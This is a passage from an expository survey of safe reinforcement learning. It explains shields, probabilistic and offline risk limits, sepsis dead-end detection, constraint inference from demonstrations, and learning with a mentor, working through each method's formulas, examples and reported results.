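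One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The program is not told how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so it has to learn how to save energy.

The shield enforces two limits that the experts did not have to work out. Opening the valve can add up to 6 litres before it can close again. From 93 litres the level can rise to 99, but from 94 it can reach 100, which breaks the requirement. The shield therefore keeps a closed valve shut above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lower the level by up to 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4.

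The game for this example has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Each state records the water level and how recently the valve moved, because both determine which actions are allowed. The earlier sepsis study added the change in dose to the patient's state for the same reason.

### Filtering before or after the choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the program a list of allowed actions to choose from, as a mask does. A *post-posed* shield replaces the program's chosen action only if it is forbidden. This design also works with a policy that nobody can retrain. The program can submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield takes the first allowed one.

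When a post-posed shield blocks an action during training, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalizing that action or crediting it with the reward that its replacement earned. Under both options, the final policy may still propose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, only the program that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

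The other tests used a smaller grid with bombs, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. In the tank, both programs found an optimal policy, but the shielded one did so sooner. None of these tasks forced the program to give up much reward for safety, so the results provide little evidence about cases where the highest-reward action is dangerous.

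Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the program never breaks the requirement as long as the environment behaves as the abstract model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking that action would leave a positive chance of a violation whatever the program did next. A coarser model is consistent with more environments, so a shield built from it blocks more actions.

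### Allowing a small risk

In medicine or traffic, almost any action has some chance of ending badly, and a shield that tolerates no risk might forbid everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate how likely each action is to end in an unsafe state. The risk $u(s,a)$ of an action is

$$u(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}u(s',a'),$$

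where an unsafe next state counts as a risk of 1. The minimum means that the program is assumed to take the safest action at every later step.

Suppose action $a$ leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.05 and is otherwise harmless. Action $b$ never leads to an unsafe state directly. Half the time, however, it leads to a state whose best action fails with probability 0.2, and the other half is harmless. Its risk is

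$$0.5\times0.2=0.1.$$

A limit of 0.08 allows $a$ and forbids $b$. A one-step check would rank $b$ as safer, because the immediate risk of $b$ is zero.

The risk of $b$ is 0.1 only if the program later takes the best action available. If it instead takes one that fails with probability 0.9, the risk is 0.45. The shield therefore has to control the later choice too, but an absolute limit can rule out every action. With a limit of 0.12, the shield allows $b$. Half the time the program then arrives in a state where even the best action has a risk of 0.2, which is over the limit.

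Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. Their shield allows an action if

$$\delta\,u(s,a)\le\min_{a'}u(s,a').$$

The shield always allows the safest action, so the program always has at least one action to choose. The shield forbids $b$ when $\delta=0.6$, because $0.6\times0.1$ is more than 0.05, but allows it when $\delta=0.5$, because $0.5\times0.1$ is exactly 0.05.

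A relative limit can also give odd results. If one action carries no risk, the shield forbids every action with any risk, however small, for any $\delta$ above zero. If the safest action fails half the time, a shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows even actions that are certain to fail. The rule suits a program that must act even when no action is safe, but it cannot guarantee a fixed level of safety.

Jansen and colleagues ran experiments in Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse. They first observed the ghosts in small mazes to predict their behaviour, then calculated the risk of being caught within ten steps. They kept the horizon short because errors in the model of the ghosts add up over time, and because the chance of an eventual violation is often 1 if the game goes on for ever. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

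| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it rarely or never led to a win against three or four ghosts. Several ghosts can surround Pac-Man over more than ten steps, which is beyond the shield's horizon. As in the cliff problem, the shield may then detect the danger too late for Pac-Man to escape.

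In the warehouse, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles at narrow crossings. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight helped very little, so a shield may be needed only in a few critical places.

### Small risks add up

A limit on each decision does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose the program meets ten states in a row where it can choose between a harmless action and one with a 5% chance of disaster. An absolute limit of 0.08 allows the risky action every time. A program that always takes it will meet disaster with probability

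$$1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40.$$

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is hard to repair, by proving that no shield can both keep the total risk below a limit and leave every safe policy alone. In the paper's example, chance sends the program to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states, whichever it is, meets the limit. But to allow every such policy, a shield must allow both fatal actions, and then it also allows a policy that always dies. The shield's decision depends only on the state the program has reached, so it can't take into account what the policy would have done in the other one.

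A shield must therefore forbid some policies that are safe. Heck and colleagues tested a pessimistic version, which assumes the worst about unseen choices. It allowed the same actions as a classical shield with no tolerance for risk. An optimistic version blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. They also built shields that start strict and allow more actions as they process recorded sequences of states and actions. These shields keep the total risk below the limit, but may need many sequences before they become permissive.

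### From recorded data to a shield

The shields described so far need a model of the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) estimates one from recorded data. Experts label the unsafe states and the target states that the program should reach. They must also say which transitions are possible, but they don't need to say how likely each one is.

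**Estimating the transitions.** For each action in each state, the algorithm counts how often each next state followed. It then puts a margin around each estimated probability:

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the action appears in that state in the data, and $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the interval for one transition is wrong. Galesloot and colleagues allow a 10% chance that any interval in the whole model is wrong and divide it equally among the transitions. With 1,000 transitions, $\delta_T$ is 0.0001, and the margin is about 0.22 when $N$ is 100 and 0.022 when $N$ is 10,000.

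**Finding the worst case.** The algorithm gives target states a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0. For every other state, it calculates the highest probability of reaching a target safely when the transitions are as unfavourable as the intervals permit:

$$\underline V(s)=\max_a\underline Q(s,a),\qquad \underline Q(s,a)=\min_T\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V(s').$$

The minimum is over all transition probabilities $T$ that lie within the intervals and sum to one, so the algorithm in effect puts as much probability as it can on the worst next states. The shield allows an action if $\underline Q(s,a)$ is above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the risk limit.

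In the two-action example, suppose the estimated risk of action $a$ is 0.05 and this is correct. With a limit of 0.08, the shield allows $a$ only if the margin is below 0.03, which takes about 5,500 records of $a$ in that state. With 1,000 records, the worst-case risk is 0.12, so the shield forbids $a$ although its true risk is below the limit.

The mask for low blood pressure forbade any treatment that clinicians rarely gave, whereas this shield may allow an action that never appears in the data, provided all its possible next states are safe enough. If even one of those states is dangerous, the shield forbids the action, because without data the probability interval is so wide that the worst case puts nearly all the probability on the dangerous state.

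**Restricting the old policy.** The program starts from the policy that produced the data, sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero, and divides the removed probability equally among the allowed actions. In the bedtime insulin example, this gives 0.55 for the small dose and 0.45 for no dose, whereas masking gave 0.6 and 0.4.

The program then looks for a better policy with an existing method called SPIBB, which Satija and colleagues also extended in their sepsis work. If an allowed action has too few records (three or fewer in most of the experiments), the program leaves its probability unchanged. It gives the remaining probability to the allowed action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. At bedtime, if "no dose" had only three records, it would keep its probability of 0.45 and the small dose would get 0.55. If both had enough records, the small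 dose would get all the probability.

### What the guarantee covers

If every state has an action that meets the limit, then, with the chosen confidence, the shield restricts the policy to actions from which the program *can* still reach a target safely with probability at least $1-\theta$. But this guarantee applies to each decision separately and doesn't count risks already taken, so small risks can add up here too. In three of the four experiments, $\theta$ was 0.2. Ten decisions that each carried an immediate risk of 0.2 would lead to an unsafe state 89% of the time.

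When no action meets the limit, Galesloot and colleagues allow the safest action and any other whose risk is within a margin $\kappa$ of it. In the earlier example, if the safest action in a state fails with probability 0.2 and another fails with probability 0.24, a shield with $\kappa=0.05$ allows both for any limit below 0.2. This keeps the program running, as the Atari Blocker did by allowing the least dangerous action, but the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

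The fallback may matter a lot in practice. One experiment used a small Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, 117,649 states and a limit of 1%. The formula requires at least 80,000 records of an action in a given state to bring the margin for a single transition down to 0.01. The shield therefore probably relied on the fallback in many of these states, so its good results in this experiment support the method but not the theorem.

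### Performance with little data

The other experiments used an 8×8 frozen lake, a boat that had to stay close to a waterfall without going over, and randomly generated problems with 50 states. Galesloot and colleagues ran every experiment 1,000 times. They compared SPIBB and another improvement method, each with and without the shield, on datasets of different sizes.

With little data, the shielded methods generally scored higher than the unshielded ones. The difference was larger in the worst 1% of runs, and largest in Pac-Man, where the average of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods mostly reached similar scores.

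On the frozen lake, the shielded policies trained on the smallest datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they chose unsafe actions. In the random problems, even the shielded policies started with slightly negative returns, because many actions carried a real risk of ending in a trap.

More data sometimes made the shielded starting policy worse. As the intervals narrowed, the worst-case risks fell, so more actions met the fixed risk limit, including some that earned less reward. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that worked well for small datasets. A hospital that collected more records would need to review its limit as the estimates improved.

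The experiments measured safety mainly by the return. Unsafe states had negative rewards and all other states had rewards of zero or more, so a negative average return proves that a policy sometimes reached an unsafe state. But a policy that occasionally sends the boat over the waterfall can still have a positive average return. Counting unsafe outcomes would have tested the shield more directly.

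The data were also more varied than hospital records. The policy that produced them chose actions at random half the time (95% of the time in the boat problem), so the algorithm had evidence about the consequences of many bad actions. Doctors avoid treatments they believe to be dangerous, so the method might need far more intensive-care records to learn as much.

### Medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of delayed danger to sepsis. They define a *dead-end* as a state in which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Death may come hours or days later, and doctors may keep treating the patient without knowing it is too late. The only label the method needs is whether each patient survived.

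Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the probability that treatment $a$ leads to a dead-end, and $F_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads to immediate death. The *security condition* says that, for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi(a\mid s)\le1-\lambda.$$

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, the policy may therefore choose it with a probability of at most 20%. A treatment is forbidden, with a probability of zero, only if it is certain to lead to one of these outcomes.

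Nobody knows in advance which patient states are dead-ends, so a program can't calculate these probabilities directly. Fatemi and colleagues instead use a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The best achievable value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is then the negative of the lowest possible probability of death after treatment $a$ in state $s$.

The Bellman equation splits this probability according to what happens next. The patient may die at once, enter a dead-end, or reach another state from which death may still follow despite the best treatment. Writing $M_D$ for the last part gives

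$$-Q_D^*(s,a)=P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)+M_D(s,a).$$

Because $M_D$ cannot be negative, $P_D+F_D$ is at most $-Q_D^*$. Any policy that satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

therefore meets the security condition for every $\lambda$ at once. The right-hand side is the patient's best chance of avoiding death after the treatment.

If the unsafe state in the two-action example is death, the values are −0.05 for $a$ and −0.1 for $b$. The policy may then choose $b$ up to 90% of the time, although a limit of 0.08 would forbid $b$. The condition restricts the policy much less than a shield does when risks are mild.

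For very sick patients, it can be impossible to cap the probability of choosing each treatment at one minus its probability of leading to a dead-end. Suppose a patient's only two treatments lead to a dead-end with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. They may be chosen with probabilities of at most 0.1 and 0.4, but these have to add up to 1. The second treatment is clearly the better choice, since it has a 40% chance of avoiding a dead-end. For patients already in a dead-end, every treatment has a cap of zero, but doctors still have to do something. A rule for such cases has to compare the available treatments with each other, as the relative shield does.

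### Warning flags in intensive care

In practice, Fatemi and colleagues used the values to warn doctors rather than to choose treatments. Their data covered 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. There were 25 possible treatments every four hours. One neural network summarized each patient's history as a state. A second estimated $Q_D^*$, and a third estimated the best chance of recovery as a check. The third would be unnecessary if the estimates were perfect.

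A treatment received a red flag if its estimated value was below −0.25 and its estimated chance of recovery was below 0.75. A patient's state received a red flag if the medians of these two estimates across all 25 treatments were below the same thresholds. The thresholds for yellow flags were −0.15 and 0.85. A red flag can therefore appear when death is far from certain, although Fatemi and colleagues expect their networks to underestimate the danger somewhat.

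They tested the flags on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Twenty-four hours before death, more than 12% of the treatments given to the patients who died had a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, the method classified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. About a third of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

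Survivors outnumber patients who died by more than nine to one, so even a low false-positive rate makes a substantial share of the flags false. If the 24-hour rates apply to one decision per patient, about 34 flags would be for patients who died and 16 for patients who lived. A doctor who treated the flag as proof of a dead-end would be wrong about a third of the time. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to withhold treatment or replace a doctor's judgement.

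Fatemi and colleagues also looked at the hours around the first flag for 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. The estimated values fell sharply four to eight hours before the flag, while doctors were greatly increasing fluids and vasopressors. The treatments patients received also had lower estimated values than the best five of the 25 treatments. They suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to some patients reaching dead-ends.

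The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with doctors responding to patients who were already getting worse. The two groups had similar organ-failure scores and estimated values beforehand, which Fatemi and colleagues take as evidence against an inherent difference between them. Doctors may still have noticed signs that weren't recorded. The definition of death adds to the uncertainty because it includes the point at which a patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. For those patients, the network partly learned to predict a decision instead of an unavoidable death.

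### When the model is wrong

All these methods depend on their models including everything the environment can do. If water can enter the tank at 3 litres per second instead of the 2 assumed in the model, the shield would still allow opening the valve at 93 litres, which would bring the level to 102. In the safety game, the program wins whenever the environment does something the model rules out, so the proof does not cover those cases.

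The intervals estimated from data protect against wrong probabilities, but not against missing transitions. If an expert says that a treatment can't cause a certain complication, the method of Galesloot and colleagues gives that complication a probability of zero. A list of every state a patient could possibly enter next would be very long. Planning for the worst case would then forbid almost every action until the hospital had an enormous number of records.

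The dead-end networks tend to err in the opposite direction. They estimate the value of the best future treatment, and when estimates are noisy, the highest one is often too high. This makes the patient's prospects look better than they are, so the method misses some dangerous treatments. The error reduces false alarms in a warning system, but in a shield it would let forbidden actions through.

A cautious shield can also prevent a program from correcting its model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the shield as the program explores. Suppose an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. The program then never tries it, so the interval never narrows, even if the true risk is 12%. An optimistic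 shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, which provides the missing data but exposes the program to a risk that may be 30%. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but with a patient, someone would have to justify the experiment before the program tried the treatment.

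## Inferring hazards that experts cannot list

A shield needs someone to label the unsafe states, and experts cannot always do that. A driving instructor knows when a learner is too close to the car in front, but may be unable to say which combinations of distance, speed and road surface are unsafe. Researchers have tried to infer this knowledge from demonstrations, judgments of finished attempts and answers to questions.

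### Rules behind the demonstrations

When a driver in a hurry waits at an empty crossing, an observer who knows about the hurry can infer that some rule forbids driving on. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* automates this inference. A program trains a policy to maximize a known reward, compares the policy's behaviour with an expert's, and assigns a cost to whatever the policy does and the expert doesn't. It then retrains the policy under these costs and repeats the comparison. Many sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, so these methods usually look for the smallest set.

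*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applied the idea to sepsis. A policy trained without constraints recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for doctors. It changed the dose by more than that amount from one step to the next 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for doctors. The researchers couldn't test an unsafe policy on real patients, so they trained a model of patients and used it to generate treatment sequences that broke the unwritten rules. A second network learned to distinguish these sequences from the doctors'.

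With the inferred constraints, the excessive doses and sudden changes disappeared. But fixed limits on the dose and its changes would have prevented them too, so this result doesn't test the researchers' claim that learned constraints adapt to each patient. The method also takes doctors' behaviour as its standard, so it would allow the common practices that the sepsis experts objected to.

### Mixing safe demonstrators

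Often nobody knows what reward the expert was pursuing. A driver who turns left at a junction may have a destination in that direction, or may know that the road ahead is dangerous. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program can still find safe policies if several demonstrators pursue different rewards but obey the same constraints.

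Their method, CoCoRL, relies on the fact that expected cost is a weighted count. Let $m_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c(s,a)$ be the cost each time. The expected cost is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}m_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Suppose the limit is 5 and two demonstrators have expected costs of 2 and 4. Before each episode, the program tosses a coin and then follows the chosen demonstrator to the end. Its visit counts are the average of theirs, so its expected cost is

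$$0.5\times2+0.5\times4=3.$$

Other weights give a cost between 2 and 4, so every mixture meets the limit. The program doesn't need the costs, the limit or the number of constraints as input, because the same argument works for each constraint separately. But it must reproduce the average visit counts. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, choosing between them at random again halfway through could steer the car into the obstacle.

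For larger problems, CoCoRL describes behaviour by a list of features, such as speed and distance to other cars, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of them. It represents each demonstrator as a point whose coordinates are their expected discounted feature totals. The safe set is the smallest convex region containing these points. Given a new destination, CoCoRL searches for the best policy whose feature totals lie in this region, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

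Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger region is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the inferred region, some combination of rewards and constraints fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. This caution can reduce performance. In the example, a policy with an expected cost of 5 would be safe, but the method excludes it until someone demonstrates a policy with an expected cost of at least 5.

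Inferring a reward function from the demonstrations instead can give unsafe results, because any reward that makes a mixture of two doses optimal also makes it optimal to give the dangerous dose every time. A penalty is a poor way to hit an intermediate target for the same reason.

### What an average leaves open

The mixture result limits expected cost, so it does not forbid any action that a demonstrator has used. If each forbidden action costs 1, the equal mixture above still takes three of them per episode on average. Like other limits on expected cost, the result also allows a few very bad episodes.

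If the features are the visit counts themselves, an action that no demonstrator took in a state has a count of zero in every mixture. The safe set therefore excludes the action completely in that state, whether it is dangerous or merely unusual.

Coarser features remove this protection. Suppose the only feature is speed, and the demonstrators average 45 and 55 km/h. A policy that alternates evenly between 20 and 80 km/h averages 50, so it falls inside the region. If the danger begins at 70, cost is not proportional to speed and the guarantee fails. Adding a feature for time spent above 70 would fix this, but someone would have to know that the danger begins there.

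Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on small grids and at a simulated road junction. On the grids, it always returned safe policies, while methods that inferred rewards broke the constraints. At the junction, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned a high return. When the search found no policy in the safe region, the car stopped before the junction and earned no return.

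In another test, the program learned among cautious drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. Copying the demonstrators became unsafe because the same manoeuvre now brought the car closer to others. CoCoRL stayed safe because it searched for a policy with acceptable feature totals in the new traffic.

The demonstrators in these tests were computer policies, which can supply as many trajectories as needed. With ten features, five constraints, 200 demonstrators and $\gamma=0.99$, the paper's bound requires about 5,000 trajectories from each demonstrator to keep any excess over a limit below 1 with 95% confidence. Real drivers would supply far fewer. The guarantee also assumes that every demonstrator is safe.

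If no demonstrator ever drove on ice, the region still excludes policies that choose icy roads, as long as one of the features records ice. Without such a feature, the program cannot distinguish an icy road from any other and may take it at normal speed.

### Scoring unfamiliar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which trains a network to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. SafeQIL uses this probability as a measure of safety and does not try to recover the constraints.

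Some earlier methods multiply such scores along a whole trajectory. A trajectory of 100 steps that each score 0.99 then gets a total of only 0.37, so slight unfamiliarity at every step makes it look unsafe. SafeQIL judges each step separately and combines the task reward $r$ with a safety penalty:

$$R=\phi(s)\,r+(1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s).$$

With a task reward of 1, a state that scores 0.9 is worth 0.89, one that scores 0.5 is worth 0.15, and one that scores 0.1 is worth −1.97. The learned action values add up these amounts over time. A program in an unfamiliar state therefore gains by returning to familiar ones.

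A high task reward can make an uncertain state more attractive than a familiar one. If $\phi$ is 0.5 and the task reward is 10, the combined reward is 4.65, much more than a familiar state with a reward of 1 provides. SafeQIL therefore finds the demonstrated state most similar to the uncertain one and uses the estimated value of the expert's action there as a cap. Suppose the cap is 8 and the estimated value of an action in the uncertain state is 12. Training then adds a loss of $0.5\times(12-8)^2=8$, which pushes the estimate down. An estimate of 7 adds no such loss. The cap is soft, so an estimate can still exceed it.

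Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks from people using a keyboard. None incurred any safety cost. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the average cost. VICRL is an inverse constrained method that estimates how likely different constraints are.

| Task | People | SafeQIL | VICRL | No safety method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
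| Drive in a circle | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with the same learning algorithm without a safety method. The cost was still far from zero, and in three tasks SafeQIL earned less than half the reward of the people it learned from. In the button task, the cost varied so much between the three training runs that the standard deviation, 73, was larger than the average.

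The evidence for the cap is mixed. Without the cap, the average cost in the goal task fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14.0. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the cap makes safety more consistent, although three runs is a small sample for comparing standard deviations.

The network scores states, not actions, so a dangerous action in a familiar state carries no immediate penalty. If the demonstrations included many bedtimes but no nights with low glucose, the large insulin dose would lose value only because it leads to unfamiliar states. The program also learns partly by acting, so it has to visit such states during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

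A state that the experts never encountered gets a low score whether it is deadly or harmless. The program therefore tends to avoid both kinds, and it has no basis for choosing between two unfamiliar options with the same score. A deadly state that closely resembles a demonstrated one gets a high score, so the program gets no warning.

### One label for a whole trajectory

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge an attempt at it. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) assume only that each trajectory is labeled safe or unsafe. The label depends on whether the trajectory's total cost exceeded some budget, but the program is given neither the costs nor the budget. Their method must infer which steps made a trajectory unsafe.

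A network reads the trajectory and estimates, after each step, the probability that everything so far counts as safe. The score of a step is the new probability divided by the previous one. If the estimates after four steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.39, the scores are about 0.98, 0.99, 0.41 and 0.98, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop in probability. Multiplying the scores gives 0.39, the probability for the whole trajectory. Training compares this product with the trajectory's label and adjusts all the scores together, so it needs no labels for individual steps.

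The scores can't exceed 1, so a later action can't make an unsafe trajectory safe again. Low and Kumar consider this reasonable for safety, where past harm usually can't be undone. This assumption fits collisions better than insulin overdoses, which can be treated with sugar if someone notices in time.

The network also keeps a summary of the past, so the same action can get different scores at different times. With a budget of 25, for example, a small cost matters much more once the total has reached 24 than it does at the start. The hazard set therefore depends on what has already happened, and the policy needs the summary as part of its state.

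TraCeS then looks for a policy under which at least 90% of trajectories are safe. To make this manageable, it requires the average logarithm of the scores to be at least $\log0.9=-0.105$, which is stricter. For example, if 95% of trajectories are certainly safe and 5% have a 0.01 probability of being safe, the average probability is 0.95, which meets the target, but the average logarithm is −0.23, which is too low. The final version also discounts later steps, which loosens the requirement. With $\gamma=0.99$, blame at step 300 counts for only 5% of its full amount.

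Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks with a true budget of 25, and it kept the average cost below 25 in all of them. In seven of the eight tasks in their main comparison, TraCeS earned between 79% and 99% of the reward of a standard method that was given the costs and the budget. In the eighth it earned more, while the standard method went over budget. In one task, a simpler model that estimated the costs and the budget directly had an average cost of 284. Such a model has trouble separating the two, because a cost of 30 exceeds a budget of 25 by the same amount as a cost of 130 exceeds a budget of 125.

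In one task TraCeS averaged a cost of 24.1 against a budget of 25, so some episodes probably went over. TraCeS also tended to assign blame just after the total crossed 25, although earlier costs had used up the budget. An expert who read the blame scores as a list of hazards would mostly miss the actions that caused those earlier costs.

A script produced all the labels without error. Each of the eight tasks needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories. At one minute per label, a person would need 67 hours to label 4,000. People would also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

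As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the old labels don't cover, so TraCeS collects new labels and retrains. It can't reliably score a hazard missing from the labelled trajectories until the policy encounters that hazard and someone labels the result. This does little harm in a simulator, but if the policy were treating patients, a patient would be harmed before the hazard was first labelled.

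### Asking before acting

A program that could recognize an unfamiliar situation could ask an expert before acting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is enough to prevent irreparable harm.

In their model, the program sees a situation $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The program never observes $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$, the probability that action $a_t$ avoids catastrophe at that step. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up, as they do under a shield. As $T$ grows, the program's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero.

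The program can stop asking only if one answer tells it something about similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Using the mentor's answer for $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the risk by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. If $L$ is 0.0005 per mg/dL of glucose, a dose that the mentor chose at 150 mg/dL is at most 0.1 percentage points riskier at 152 mg/dL than the mentor's own choice there.

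This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the program asks the mentor falls to zero, then in some cases the program will almost certainly cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Both actions are safe at the borders, so the program learns nothing about one section from an answer in the next.

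Suppose there are a million steps, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. At least 29,000 sections get no questions, so the program has to guess between two actions there. It guesses wrong about 483,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 120,000, so the chance of surviving all of them is about 2%.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too complex. Roughly, the main theorem is that if a program could learn such a policy when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn it when they are irreparable, provided it can ask for help and local generalization holds. The program's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help then both go to zero.

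The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the candidate disagrees with one of the mentor's answers, which keeps mistakes rare. At each step, it picks a candidate according to the weights and finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action that candidate proposes. If that situation is close enough, the algorithm takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. This distance check limits the harm a mistake can do. For example, if the candidate proposes the small dose at a glucose of 152 and the mentor once gave the small dose at 150, the algorithm gives it. If the nearest such answer was at 200, it asks.

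### Reward, distance and the mentor's own limits

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to Markov decision processes in which the program also has to earn reward and can never start again. The paper gives the example of a program choosing between two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the program can only guess. With a mentor, and under assumptions similar to the 2024 model's, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help again falls to zero.

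The share of steps that require a question can fall extremely slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is questions on 3% of them when $n$ is 1, 53% when $n$ is 10, and 93% when $n$ is 89, as in the low-blood-pressure study. The researchers say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded data could reduce the questions considerably.

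The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly. For example, the researchers note that a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as alike. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an unsolved problem.

Asking a mentor deals with new dangers better than demonstrations or labels do, because an unfamiliar situation prompts a question before any harm occurs. But this works only if the danger shows up in the program's measurements. A patient with an unrecorded allergy looks familiar, so the program doesn't ask. The mentor also has to know the answer. In the model, the mentor has an action for every situation, even those the mentor has never met. If that action is a bad guess, copying it adds no loss in the theorems, because loss is measured only relative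 to the mentor. The program may then repeat the guess in similar situations.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a program that considers a very wide range of possible worlds and hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes acting on its own risky. The paper proves that the program's own policy won't trigger any event with a sufficiently simple description until a mentor has triggered it. This protects against some disasters that no expert foresaw, as long as no mentor causes them first. The method is purely theoretical so far, and the paper leaves finding a version that a computer can run to future work.

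*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers the case where no mentor is available and lets the program abstain instead of asking. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The program starts with only two assumptions, that acting is worthwhile in a typical situation and that the reward changes gradually with distance from it. The algorithm tries acting near the typical situation and abstains in regions where the results show harm.

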